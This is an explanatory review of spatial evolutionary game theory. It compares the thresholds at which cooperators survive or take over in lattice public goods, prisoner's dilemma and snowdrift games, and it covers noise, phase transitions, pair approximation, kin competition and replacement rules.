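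The players someone plays with and the players it copies need not match exactly. When payoffs are accumulated on a lattice, a player's payoff depends on twelve other sites, but it copies only four of them. Peña and Rochat tested what happens when players can copy everyone with whom they share a group. On a ring, this helped cooperators slightly but consistently. On networks with hubs it hurt them, even when players were more likely to copy those with whom they shared more games. So whether an exact match helps cooperators depends on the network, whereas copying from the whole population removes the feedback altogether.

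### Why cooperators need more than the straight-border value

If straight borders decided the outcome, cooperators would survive with accumulated payoffs whenever r was above 2.27. Perc, Jordan and colleagues report a survival threshold of 3.74 in simulations at intermediate noise. The table above shows several reasons for the gap.

At r = 3 the sides of a large square block of cooperators advance, but each corner cooperator earns 2.8, less than the adjacent defectors' 3. In a 2 × 2 block every cooperator is at a corner, and each earns only 1.6 against the adjacent defectors' 3. A random start produces far more small clusters than large ones. Larger clusters therefore have to exist at the start, or form by chance, before cooperators can benefit from a long border.

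A straight border also becomes rough as soon as it moves. If players update one at a time, one border defector switches first, creating a cooperator one site ahead of the border. At r = 3 this new cooperator earns 2.2, while the defectors on either side of it, which now have an extra contributor nearby, earn 5.4. At low noise, the new cooperator switches back if it compares itself with either of them, which happens in half of its updates. Each of the two defectors switches to cooperation if it compares itself with the cooperator behind it, which earns 7, and this happens in a quarter of its updates. The advance is therefore as likely to be reversed as to widen. This is the group-game version of the effect that disrupted the straight borders in Huberman and Glance's simulation, and here the new cooperator earns less than the defectors beside it until r exceeds 8.33.

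Defectors can also push into the interior of a cluster. When a line of defectors one site wide enters a field of cooperators, the defector at its tip has 17 units of weighted contributions and the cooperator in front of it has 22. The cooperator's lead of 5 makes up for what it contributes only if r is above 5. At r = 3 the tip defector earns 10.2 and the cooperator 8.2, so the line grows longer while the straight borders elsewhere still move in the cooperators' favour.

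Flores and colleagues classified these moves for focal payoffs, where there are only three thresholds. Cooperators can expand along straight edges above r = 5/3 and at corners above 5/2, while some defector intrusions remain possible until r = 5. Between 5/2 and 5 both kinds of move occur, and the outcome depends on which is more frequent. On the square lattice with four neighbours and almost no noise, intrusions are more frequent and cooperators die out. The focal straight-edge threshold of 5/3 is therefore almost useless for predicting survival. The corresponding threshold for accumulated payoffs is a better guide but still too low.

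### Why the last defectors are hard to remove

The last row of the table has the same threshold as the first. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4r, and each of its neighbours earns 23r/5 − 5, so the neighbours do better only if r is above 25/3. The thresholds match because swapping all cooperators and defectors on the lattice changes each player's weighted contributions from some number w to 25 − w. This leaves the gap between the two rivals, and so the threshold, unchanged. Cooperators therefore need the same r to beat a cluster of defectors as a cooperator cluster of the same shape needs to hold its ground.

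Defectors therefore do better alone than in blocks. At r = 5, a lone defector earns 20 against its neighbours' 18, and neighbours begin to imitate it. In a 2 × 2 block, each defector earns 14 while the cooperators touching the block earn 15, so the block starts to shrink. For r between 4.17 and 8.33, defectors can thus persist in small, shifting groups that never grow large. Focal payoffs make them even more durable, because a lone defector then earns exactly 1 more than each neighbouring cooperator at any r.

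Noise can still eliminate defectors at a lower multiplication factor. Perc, Jordan and colleagues put the threshold at which cooperators take over, for accumulated payoffs, at 5.49 rather than 8.33. At 5.49 a lone defector earns only 1.7 more than each neighbour, so with K = 0.5 it would copy a neighbour in about 3% of its comparisons. Once the last defector switches, defection cannot return because there is no one left to copy it from.

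### Square and honeycomb lattices compared

In 2003, Hauert and Szabó studied how much the choice of lattice matters. Their "honeycomb" lattice has one player in each hexagonal cell, so each player has six neighbours. Most later work calls this lattice triangular and reserves "honeycomb" for one with three neighbours per player, which Hauert has called triangular.

Their procedure differed from the 2002 one in several ways. Each player kept a running average of its payoffs from all the games it had taken part in, including those that neighbours initiated, and reset it after switching strategy. A player copied only neighbours with a higher score, with a probability proportional to the difference, so it never copied a less successful neighbour by mistake. The simulations began with 80% cooperators on a 200 × 200 grid, to avoid losing them by chance at the start, and ran for 5,000 Monte Carlo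 steps before measurement. These are the approximate thresholds:

| Neighbours | Group size | Cooperators survive above r = | Defectors vanish above r = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.675 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.735 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 7 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 9 | 3.265 | 4.73 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because only the lattice changes. In each round a player met one random neighbour. Cooperators survived at lower r with six neighbours than with eight, and eliminated defectors sooner. Hauert and Szabó attribute this to the number of potential partners, since more connections expose a cluster to more exploitation. But the two lattices also differ in how many neighbours adjacent players share, so the number of connections may not be the whole explanation.

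In the other three rows, group size and lattice change together. Hauert and Szabó conclude that cooperation is harder to establish in larger groups, which Hauert attributes to larger groups being exploited more efficiently. In the table, the multiplication factor r that cooperators need to survive rises with group size. But a contributor gets back only r/G of each contribution, and the threshold for this personal return falls as groups grow, from 0.48 with five players to 0.39 with seven and 0.36 with nine.

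Hauert's 2005 online tutorial separates the two influences by keeping every group at four players and r at 3.4, with pairwise comparison at a noise level of 0.1. A player with more than three neighbours plays with three of them chosen at random. The share of cooperators settled at about 78% with three neighbours, 65% with four, 65% with six and 28% with eight. More neighbours generally meant fewer cooperators, but four and six gave about the same share. Hauert suggests that two effects compete. Choosing co-players at random from a larger neighbourhood adds noise, which favours defectors. But adjacent players have two neighbours in common on the six-neighbour lattice and none on the four-neighbour lattice, and shared neighbours help cooperators stay together.

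On the square lattice with four neighbours, the 2003 survival threshold of 2.4 is just above the straight-border value of 2.27 and far below the 2002 threshold of 4.526. Part of the drop from 2002 must come from the change in how players were scored. The 2003 model used the average payoff over all five groups, which ranks players in the same order as the accumulated payoff, while the 2002 model used focal payoffs. The copying rules also changed, and the two papers alone are not enough to determine how much of the difference each change explains.

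## Extinction, coexistence and takeover: the transitions measured, 1998–2009

Counting payoffs at a border gives a different threshold for every shape of cluster, but a simulated population has only two, a survival threshold above which cooperators persist and a takeover threshold above which defectors vanish. The physicists György Szabó and Csaba Tőke established the approach to measuring them in their 1998 paper *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. They treated the loss of cooperators as a phase transition, a change in the state of a large system when one parameter passes a critical value, as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism.

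### Noise in the prisoner's dilemma

Szabó and Tőke kept Nowak and May's payoffs, including each player's game with itself, but replaced the deterministic copying rule with pairwise comparison at noise K, updating one random player at a time. In their main version, each player had four neighbours on a grid with sides of 200 to 1,000 sites. They varied b, the payoff of a defector that meets a cooperator.

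At a noise level of K = 0.5, cooperators took over the grid when b was below 1.2687, coexisted with defectors between 1.2687 and 1.6644, and died out above 1.6644. With less noise (K = 0.1), they survived up to b = 1.8472. They did worse with eight neighbours, dying out before b reached 1.4 at all three noise levels tested (0.02 to 0.5), well short of the disputed range of 1.8 to 2.

Randomness also helped cooperators by letting small groups of defectors move, merge and disappear. In the deterministic model, when b is only slightly above 1, these groups can stay in fixed positions forever, and their number depends on the starting arrangement. In the noisy model, a lone defector earns 4b, more than anyone else on the grid, so a neighbour soon copies it. Each of the two defectors then earns only 3b, while the cooperators beside them earn 4. If b is below 4/3, one of the two soon switches back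 to cooperating, and if the original defector is the one that switches, the group has moved by one site. Moving groups meet and merge, and a copying error occasionally removes one. Cooperators can therefore take over completely although b is above 1, and the starting arrangement no longer matters.

These thresholds depend heavily on self-interaction. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2021) reports that without it, cooperators on the same lattice at K = 0.5 die out once b exceeds 1.0655, compared with 1.6644 when each player also plays itself.

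### Three phases in the group game

As r rises, the public goods game on a square lattice passes through the same three outcomes, from all defectors to coexistence to all cooperators. In 2002, Szabó and Hauert found that cooperators survive above r = 4.526, using focal payoffs and K = 0.1 on grids with sides of 400 to 2,000 sites. For accumulated payoffs and K = 0.5, Perc, Jordan and colleagues give a survival threshold of 3.74 and a takeover threshold of 5.49, and credit both to a 2009 study by Szolnoki and colleagues. The mixed-population threshold of 5 lies between these two values, so the lattice helps cooperators when r is below 5 and defectors when r is above 5.

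The two survival values, 4.526 and 3.74, differ because cooperators further back from the border raise a border cooperator's income only when payoffs are accumulated. The simulations also used different K, but this doesn't explain the gap, because accumulated payoffs are sums over five groups, and K = 0.5 with them is as much noise as K = 0.1 with focal payoffs.

Szabó and Hauert's cost of 0.1 for switching strategy explains little of the gap. Flores, Vainstein and colleagues (*Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, 2023) ran the focal game without this cost and found a threshold of about 4.58 at the same noise. Changing the noise, K, didn't close the gap either, as the lowest threshold they found for focal payoffs, at the most favourable K, was about 4.3.

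### Wandering colonies and directed percolation

Just above the survival threshold, Szabó and Hauert saw a few isolated colonies of cooperators surrounded by defectors, as Szabó and Tőke had seen in the prisoner's dilemma. The colonies drift and keep changing size and shape. A colony can split in two, disappear, or merge with another, which improves its chances of survival. Well above the threshold, colonies divide often enough to replace those that die, but below it they don't. Once the last colony has gone, cooperation can't return because there are no cooperators left to copy.

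An infection spreads in much the same way. Each case may infect its neighbours or recover, and the disease cannot return after the last recovery. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, use this analogy to explain why they expect such transitions to belong to directed percolation, a class of models named after liquid seeping through a porous material in one direction, with time taking the place of that direction. Near the threshold, all models in the class follow the same law. In two dimensions, the share of the vanishing type is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.584.

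Szabó and Hauert fitted this law to their simulations, with the share of cooperators proportional to (r − 4.526) raised to the power 0.55 ± 0.03. For the prisoner's dilemma at K = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke had measured an exponent of 0.56 ± 0.03. Because the exponent is below 1, the share rises steeply just above the threshold. If the exponent is 0.584, cutting the distance to the threshold a hundredfold reduces the share of cooperators only about fifteenfold.

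Agreement with the exponent 0.584 supports the picture of colonies that branch and die, but it doesn't show that the threshold of 4.526 is generally important. Hauert explains in the 2005 online tutorial that minor changes in the updating procedure usually move the threshold but leave the exponent unchanged, so lattice studies can agree on the kind of transition while reporting very different thresholds.

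At the takeover threshold, small groups of defectors wander among cooperators. Szabó and Tőke expected the same law there and found it at K = 0.5, with an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05, but not at K = 0.1. They suggested that at low noise the rates at which groups of defectors move and vanish change so sharply with b that the law appears only very close to the threshold. Hauert saw something similar in groups of five on a lattice with eight neighbours, where each player met four neighbours chosen at random. Cooperators vanished below r = 3 and defectors above 3.65, and the defectors' share seemed to fall linearly. Hauert also suspects a power law close to the threshold, but testing this would take extremely long simulations.

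The evidence for directed percolation is thinner for group games than for pair games. Szolnoki and colleagues wrote in 2011 that it had been confirmed only for lattice prisoner's dilemmas. Szabó and Hauert's 2002 measurement arguably belongs with the pair games, although it used a group game, because with focal payoffs a group game reduces to prisoner's dilemmas between neighbours. For games with accumulated payoffs, Szolnoki and colleagues checked for directed percolation in only a few cases because of the computing time required.

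### Why pairs of sites are not enough

Szabó and Hauert also tried to calculate the survival threshold using pair approximation. The equation for a mixed population tracks only the share of cooperators, whereas pair approximation tracks the probability of each combination of strategies on two adjacent sites: two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each. It then estimates the probability of any larger arrangement from these pairs. For example, if a cooperator's neighbour is a cooperator with probability 0.6, the approximation assumes that this probability applies to each of its neighbours, regardless of the others' strategies.

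Pair approximation gave 2.694, far below the simulated 4.526. Szabó and Hauert attributed the difference to correlations among more than two sites. The previous section's condition for focal payoffs, r > 5/(1 + d), shows how these correlations matter. Here d is the number of cooperating neighbours the cooperator has minus the number the defector has. Pair approximation treats a player's neighbours as connected only through that player, as on a tree. When cooperators are rare, a defector at the edge of a colony therefore has only one cooperating neighbour. If that neighbour has two cooperating neighbours of its own, d is 1, and r has to exceed only 2.5.

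On a square lattice the branches rejoin in loops of four sites. A defector in the notch of a stepped border touches two cooperators, each of which may have only two cooperating neighbours. Then d is 0 and the cooperators need r above 5. Small, ragged colonies have many such notches, which would explain why the true threshold is close to 5 while pair approximation puts it close to 2.5. Consistent with this, Takiguchi and Nemoto simulated the focal game on a random network in which every player has four neighbours and short loops are rare, and found that without noise cooperators survived down to r = 2.5, close to the pair approximation's estimate.

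Szabó and Tőke improved the calculation by following blocks of four, five and six sites. For four neighbours, all three block sizes agreed well with the simulations inside the coexistence range, where pairs were clearly off. They failed near the thresholds because no small block can represent colonies that are far apart and fluctuate as a whole. There, the blocks of four and six predicted that cooperators would decline linearly to zero, and the block of five predicted a sudden jump, while the simulations followed the power law.

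Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, still consider pair approximation inexact under strong selection. It has become much more useful under weak selection, where payoffs hardly affect copying and the equations simplify. For noise levels like those in Szabó and Hauert's study, researchers still find thresholds mainly by simulation.

### How the thresholds depend on noise

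Copying errors break up clusters, but in the pair game their effect on cooperators depends on the lattice, as Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki found in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005). On the square lattice without self-interaction, cooperators withstood the highest b when the noise K was about 0.32. As K went to 0 or became very large, the limit fell to b = 1, so the lattice gave them no protection. On the kagomé lattice, which also has four neighbours per player, cooperators survived up to b = 1.5 without noise, and this limit fell steadily as noise increased.

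The kagomé lattice contains triangles of mutual neighbours and the square lattice does not, but triangles alone are not enough to help cooperators. On a third lattice, each player was linked to the other three members of a group of four and to one player in a neighbouring group. This lattice has a clustering coefficient of 1/2, higher than the kagomé lattice's 1/3, yet cooperators fared almost exactly as they did on the square lattice. Szabó and colleagues therefore conjectured that cooperators survive at very low noise only where overlapping triangles form a connected network across the whole lattice.

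In 2009, Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and Szabó asked whether the same holds for larger groups. They used accumulated payoffs, random starts with half cooperators, grids with sides of 400 to 1,600 sites and up to 100,000 Monte Carlo steps. They mapped both thresholds over a wide range of K and r, dividing each by G to compare groups of different sizes. On every lattice they ran the game in pairs and in groups made up of a player and all its neighbours, which meant five players on the square lattice, four on the honeycomb and seven on the triangular lattice. They also ran it in pairs and groups of five on a random network with four neighbours per player.

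With pairs on the square lattice, the survival threshold was lowest at an intermediate K and returned to r = G at both extremes, as the 2005 study would suggest. With groups of five, it fell steadily as K fell, so there was no best level of noise above zero. The honeycomb lattice and the random network showed the same change from pairs to groups. On the triangular lattice, which already contains overlapping triangles, the threshold fell steadily as K fell for both pairs and groups of seven. Cooperators on the square lattice also survived at a lower r/G in groups of five than in pairs at any K, although they needed a slightly higher r/G to take over.

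Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the change to the indirect links that overlapping groups create. Two players on opposite sides of a third both belong to the group centred on that third player, so the three form a triangle in terms of payoffs. Such triangles overlap across the whole lattice. If this explanation is right, payoff links alone are enough to produce the change, without any change in who copies whom.

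### Testing the explanation with focal payoffs

The 2009 study didn't test games with focal payoffs, which also have groups of five but lack the indirect links. If group size itself changes the effect of noise, the threshold should fall steadily with K in these games too. If overlap between groups is responsible, they should behave like the pair game.

The focal game behaves like the pair game. Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, ran it on a 100 × 100 grid. At K = 0.01, defectors won below r = 5 and cooperators won above it, as in a mixed population. At r = 4.8, cooperators were most common at an intermediate noise level. Flores and colleagues (2023) confirmed this by keeping K at 0.1 and varying the size c of each contribution, which is equivalent to changing the noise to K/c because all payoffs scale with c. The best effective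 noise for cooperation was about 0.25. On the triangular lattice, by contrast, the threshold for focal payoffs fell steadily with noise.

The table lists survival thresholds on the square lattice with four neighbours and groups of five, without a switching cost. The second-to-last column gives K, divided by 5 for accumulated payoffs so that the two kinds of game are comparable.

| Payoffs | K | Noise per group | Cooperators survive above r = |
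|---|---|---|---|
| Focal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Focal | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| Focal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.58 |
| Focal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.3 |
| Accumulated | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.74 |
| Accumulated | 1.9 | 0.38 | 4.33 |
| Accumulated | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The row for K = 1.9 comes from Szolnoki and Chen, who kept K at 0.5 but multiplied all payoffs in the group game by 0.266 to make them comparable with those of a pair game. Shrinking the payoffs has the same effect as raising the noise, here to about K = 1.9, and it raised the threshold from 3.74 to 4.33.

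Flores and colleagues give a simple reason why some noise helps cooperators in the focal game on the square lattice. Without noise, cooperators die out at every r below 5 and win at every r above it, so noise cannot hurt them below 5 or help them above it. Guan and colleagues also found that noise can hurt cooperators above 5. At r between 5.1 and 6, with players updating one at a time, the share of cooperators fell as noise rose from very low levels and recovered when it rose further.

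So the evidence favours group overlap over group size itself. It also means that the title of the 2009 study, *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, is too broad, since the result depends on accumulating payoffs. Triangles probably don't explain everything either. Takiguchi and Nemoto's random network has hardly any, but without noise cooperators survived there at r = 2.5 with focal payoffs, half the value needed on the square lattice. At low noise, the square lattice's loops of four sites may harm cooperators as much as its lack of triangles does.

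In games with accumulated payoffs, cooperators and defectors also continue to coexist over a range of r as K approaches 0, on every lattice studied by 2011. In pair games on the square lattice, the range of coexistence shrinks to zero.

In *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, Javarone and Battiston (2016) simulated 10,000 players with accumulated payoffs. As the noise level K rose, the survival and takeover thresholds converged, meeting at r = 5 when K was about 10. At still higher K, every run ended with a single type, but near r = 5 either type could win. At K = 10,000, r made almost no difference, and the game was close to the voter model, in which each player copies a random neighbour regardless of payoffs. In a second set of runs, some players used K = 0.5 while the others ignored payoffs. Cooperators and defectors coexisted even when only about 3% of the players used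 K = 0.5.

### How far to trust the numbers

Small grids tend to place the survival threshold too high and the takeover threshold too low, because a rare type can die out by chance. If cooperators make up 1% of the population, a 100 × 100 grid has 100 of them, perhaps in a handful of colonies, while a 1,600 × 1,600 grid has 25,600. Hauert advises choosing a grid large enough that the random swings in a type's share are much smaller than the share itself. This gets harder near a threshold because the swings grow. Stopping a run too early has the opposite effect and makes coexistence look wider than it is, because a type that is slowly dying out is still there when the simulation ends.

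The studies differ greatly in grid size and run length. Guan and colleagues, like Flores and colleagues, used 100 × 100 grids and 100,000 Monte Carlo steps, so their thresholds are precise enough for comparing noise levels but not reliable to a second decimal place. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc's 2011 study used up to 5,000 × 5,000 sites and ten million steps. The benchmark values have held up reasonably well. In Javarone and Battiston's population of only 10,000 players, the thresholds approached 3.75 and 5.5 as the share of payoff-sensitive players approached 100%. The order of updating adds another small uncertainty. At K = 0.1, Guan and colleagues found fewer cooperators at low r and more at high r when all players updated at once.

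Slow relaxation is the larger problem at the takeover threshold, particularly when noise is low. In the focal game at K = 0.01 and r above 5, a lone defector earns 1 more than each neighbouring cooperator, so it copies one of them with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, in practice never. When a neighbour copies it, the two defectors earn less than the cooperators around them, and one of the two switches back. Takiguchi and Nemoto compare the way these groups of one or two defectors move to an inchworm. The groups disappear only by running into each other. In simulations on random networks without noise, the share of defectors fell in inverse proportion to time until a single group was left. If players update one at a time, the full cooperation that Guan and colleagues report above r = 5 must therefore include at least one defector.

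Takiguchi and Nemoto raise the same objection to the 2009 study. In their view, Szolnoki and colleagues counted the range from r = 6.25 to 8.33 at zero noise as full cooperation, although defectors there become ever rarer without dying out. The payoffs on the square lattice support this, because a lone defector outscores its neighbours when r is below 8.33. The correction hardly changes the amount of cooperation in that range, but it raises the takeover threshold at zero noise by about 2.

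Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc explained in 2011 that they used K = 0.5 because the results are typical of low noise and the simulations settle quickly enough to measure. At this value, copying errors remove the last defectors within a reasonable time.

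## How the rule of replacement can cancel the gain from clustering, 1992–2009

When noise is very high, the survival threshold on the square lattice returns to r = 5, the value for a mixed population, although players still meet and copy only their neighbours. Evolutionary biologists had reached a similar result in 1992 by studying competition between relatives. William Hamilton, whose theory of kin selection explains altruism by the genes that relatives share, called a population viscous if its members stay close to where they were born. Neighbours in a viscous population are alike, so an altruist's help mostly reaches other altruists, but they also compete with each other for the same few places.

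### Neighbours as competitors

Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin simulated females that bred on a grid, helped their neighbours and had offspring that could settle nearby. At every dispersal rate, altruism spread only if helping gave the altruist herself a net benefit, as in a mixed population. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, proved the same result for a population divided into patches.

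Each of Taylor's patches holds N breeding females. In the simplest version they reproduce asexually, so offspring are identical to their mothers. An altruist loses c and produces a benefit b, which all N females on the patch, including the altruist, share equally. With c = 1, b = r and N = G, this is the public goods game. Each female then has many offspring, slightly more if her payoff is higher, and dies. An offspring stays on the patch with probability s and otherwise leaves for a distant one. Finally, the offspring on each patch, including those that arrived from elsewhere, compete for its N places.

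Taylor counted all the offspring that one altruistic act adds or removes, weighting each by its relatedness to the altruist. R is the average relatedness between the altruist and the offspring from her patch, including her own.

| Effect of the act | Offspring | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| The altruist has fewer offspring | −c | 1 |
| The patch has more offspring | b | R |
| Extra offspring that stay take places from others | −s(b − c) | sR |

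The competition is in the last row. The relatedness there is sR because a displaced individual comes from the altruist's patch only with probability s. Altruism spreads if the total is positive:

W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R

R itself depends on dispersal. Two offspring from one patch have the same mother with probability 1/N. If they have different mothers, both mothers grew up on the patch with probability s², and in that case their relatedness is R too. This gives

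R = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)s²R

Take five females per patch, r = 3 and offspring that stay at home nine times out of ten. R is then 0.57, and the benefit, weighted by relatedness, is worth 1.70 against a cost of 1. But competition takes away 0.92, so the total is −0.22. If all offspring left, R would be 0.2 and the total −0.4. Combining the two equations gives

W = (1 − s²R)(b/N − c)

The first factor is always positive, so altruism spreads only if b/N > c. In the public goods game this means r > G, which is also the threshold for a mixed population. Limited dispersal slows the loss of contributors but can't reverse it. Taylor found the same condition for sexual reproduction.

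In a second paper that year, Taylor (1992) studied homogeneous populations in general and noted that Hamilton had already raised the problem. By 1971, Hamilton considered a population without long-range migration or room to expand "rather hostile to altruism".

Under Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads if the benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the cost. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) argues that the rule still works if relatedness is measured against the local competitors. In Taylor's model, this makes the altruist's average relatedness to the N females on her patch, including herself, exactly 1/N. Her relatedness to herself accounts for all of this, so her average relatedness to the others is zero.

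Whether the gain is cancelled depends on when individuals help each other. Taylor also considered a version in which each female has k offspring, who help one another just before they disperse. The condition is still b/N > c, but the group now has kN members. With five females and four offspring each, the benefit is split twenty ways, and altruism can spread even though an altruist gets back only about a quarter of what it gives up. This is possible because most of the extra offspring go on to compete with strangers.

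*Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) mentions that leaving some sites empty can also prevent the cancellation, because extra offspring then have somewhere to go. It also cites work on fig wasps in which intense local competition prevented cooperation between close relatives. Whitlock (2011) later argued that exact cancellation needs restrictive conditions. It fails, for example, when a few individuals leave most of the offspring, which makes the effective population size smaller than the number of individuals.

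The lattice models in the previous sections have no empty sites, and individuals compete with the same neighbours they interact with. Doebeli and Hauert expected competition between relatives to harm cooperators most in such models. Cooperators survive in them anyway, so Doebeli and Hauert thought the 1992 results might be too pessimistic.

### Who competes for a site

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) showed that, under weak selection, the outcome depends on how players replace one another. In its pair game, a cooperator pays a cost c for each of its k neighbours, and each neighbour receives a benefit b. This b is different from Nowak and May's b, which is the temptation payoff.

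Their measure of success is the fixation probability, the chance that a single cooperator, placed at random in a population of defectors, eventually takes over. If payoffs had no effect, every player's lineage would be equally likely to take over, so the probability would be 1/N in a population of N. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is above 1/N. The fixation probability does not measure whether cooperators can persist alongside defectors. In a population of 500, the threshold is 0.2%, so selection can favour a cooperator even if its lineage dies out more than 99% of the time.

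Two replacement rules lead to opposite results on whether clustering helps cooperators. Under death-birth replacement, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, with chances proportional to their fitness. Under birth-death replacement, a player reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

The difference is easiest to see on a ring, where every player has two neighbours and the descendants of a lone cooperator always form one unbroken cluster. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1. At one end of the cluster, the payoffs are:

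| Player | Payoff | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator behind the border | 2b − 2c | 4 |
| Cooperator at the border | b − 2c | 1 |
| Defector at the border | b | 3 |
| Defector behind the border | 0 | 0 |

Under birth-death updating, the border moves when one of the two border players reproduces into the other's site, so the relevant payoffs are the defector's 3 and the cooperator's 1. The gap is 2c however large b is, because the border cooperator receives b from the cooperator behind it but gives b to the border defector.

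Under death-birth updating, the competitors are two steps apart. If the border defector dies, the border cooperator (payoff 1) competes with the defector behind the border (0). If the border cooperator dies, the cooperator behind it (4) competes with the border defector (3). In both cases the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by b − 2c, so the cluster tends to grow if b/c > 2.

On other networks, clusters break into pieces, so Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation. Under weak selection, a cooperator competing for an empty site has on average exactly one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than a competing defector has. Its lead is therefore b − ck, and selection favours cooperation under death-birth if

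b/c > k

Under birth-death, a cooperator gains no advantage from its one extra cooperating neighbour, because the competing defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. The benefits cancel, the cooperator is left with a deficit of ck, and selection never favours cooperation. Taylor's result involves the same kind of cancellation, in which only the effect of an act on the altruist herself remains.

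Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied a rule under which a random player either keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour, with chances proportional to fitness. The player's current strategy now competes with those of its neighbours, and the condition for favouring cooperation rises to b/c > k + 2.

Simulations tested the death-birth rule, b/c > k, in populations of 100 and 500, with up to ten neighbours per player and a million runs for each estimate. A benefit-to-cost ratio above k was necessary for selection to favour cooperators but not quite sufficient, though the rule was more accurate in the larger population. It fitted less well on networks in which a few players have very many neighbours. A group game with focal payoffs converts into pair games, and the rule then becomes r > G/2, where r is the multiplication factor and G is the group size.

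Pairwise comparison, the standard rule in lattice studies, belongs with birth-death updating because each player compares itself with an adjacent player. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) applies formulas that Ohtsuki and Nowak derived for random networks under weak selection. Under these formulas, the network does not change the outcome of any prisoner's dilemma when players update by pairwise comparison. This agrees with the return to r = 5 at high noise, but the cancellation does not hold at the lower noise levels used in most lattice studies.

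In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) compared replacement rules in group games. Players on a 70 × 70 lattice formed groups of five with four of their eight neighbours, and each additional contribution to a pool was worth 10% less than the one before. With the same payoffs, about 90% of players cooperated under death-birth and 18% under birth-death. About a third cooperated under what Roca and colleagues call the replicator rule, in which a player copies a random neighbour only if that neighbour earned more, with a probability proportional to how much more.

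Cooperators survived even under birth-death in Hauert's runs, which began with half the players cooperating and measured how many remained. Ohtsuki and colleagues asked whether one cooperator would take over under weak selection. When contributions had constant value, cooperators disappeared below an r of about 2.5, and Hauert reports that this threshold hardly depended on the replacement rule. The rule had a much larger effect on how many cooperators there were.

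### A game in which the lattice does harm

In 2004, Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that lattice structure often lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. Hauert explains the game in *Cooperation in structured populations* (2004), a tutorial that accompanies the paper. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the snow costs c, which is less than b. If both shovel, each earns b − c/2. If only one shovels, the shoveler earns b − c and the other earns b. If neither shovels, both earn 0.

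A player therefore does best by cooperating against a defector and defecting against a cooperator. Each type does well when it is rare, so the two coexist even in a well-mixed population. The share of cooperators settles at 1 − u, where u = c/(2b − c) is the relative cost of cooperating.

Hauert and Doebeli found more cooperators on a lattice than in a mixed population only when u was small. At moderate u there were fewer, and at high u they died out on the lattice, although a mixed population would have kept some. They used the replicator rule and a variant in which all neighbours compete for the site at once. The tutorial reports the same pattern on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, whether players updated together or one at a time.

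The shape of the clusters explains this. If payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0, a cooperator earns 1 − u against a defector, who earns 1 + u. With four neighbours, a lone cooperator among defectors earns 4(1 − u), while each defector next to it earns 1 + u. The lone cooperator does better whenever u is below 0.6, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it always does worse. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4(1 + u) and each neighbour earns 4 − u, so the defector also earns more than its neighbours.

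Both types can therefore push thin lines into each other's territory. In a simulation on EvoLudo, the site that hosts Hauert's tutorials, a broad stripe of cooperators first expands along its straight edges, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and then grows branches, some of which break off. Once the edges are ragged, defectors enter the stripe and reduce it to a skeleton. The thin branches have hardly any interior, unlike the compact clusters of the prisoner's dilemma, so most cooperators are open to exploitation. In *Cooperate with thy neighbour*, a commentary on the paper, Taylor and Day (2004) note that cooperators might do better with random partners.

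The weak-selection formula for pairwise comparison on random networks gives a similar picture. For the snowdrift game it changes the share of cooperators from 1 − u to

1 − u + (1 − 2u)/(k − 2)

The network therefore helps cooperators when u is below one half and harms them above it. With four neighbours, the network lowers the share of cooperators from 40% to 30% at u = 0.6, and from 25% to 0 at u = 0.75. In Hauert and Doebeli's simulations, the harm began at lower costs.

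Hauert and Doebeli found that the lattice harmed cooperation across a range of lattice types, but the harm also depends on the rule of replacement. In the 2006 study, Hauert chose three versions of a group snowdrift game in which half of a well-mixed population would be cooperators. Under the replicator rule, the lattice lowered the share of cooperators to about a third in one version, left it unchanged in another and raised it in the third. Under the birth-death and death-birth rules, it raised the share in all three. Timothy Killingback and Doebeli had also found more cooperation on a lattice in 1996, with players that copied their most successful neighbour.

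Taylor and Day were puzzled that clusters change shape at the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, where the cost of cooperating equals its benefit. Roca and colleagues point out that Nowak and May's payoffs lie almost exactly on this boundary and that payoffs change continuously across it. They argue that earlier studies disagreed about the lattice because they used different update rules. Nowak and May, whose players copied the best neighbour, found that it helped cooperators, while Hauert and Doebeli, whose players followed the replicator rule, found that it harmed them. When Roca and colleagues used the same rule on both sides of the boundary, the effect of the lattice changed smoothly.

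### Players that do not imitate

All the rules so far spread strategies by copying or reproduction. Economists more often assume that a player chooses the best reply to what its neighbours did in the previous round. Such a player considers its neighbours' strategies but not their payoffs, and can adopt a strategy that none of them uses.

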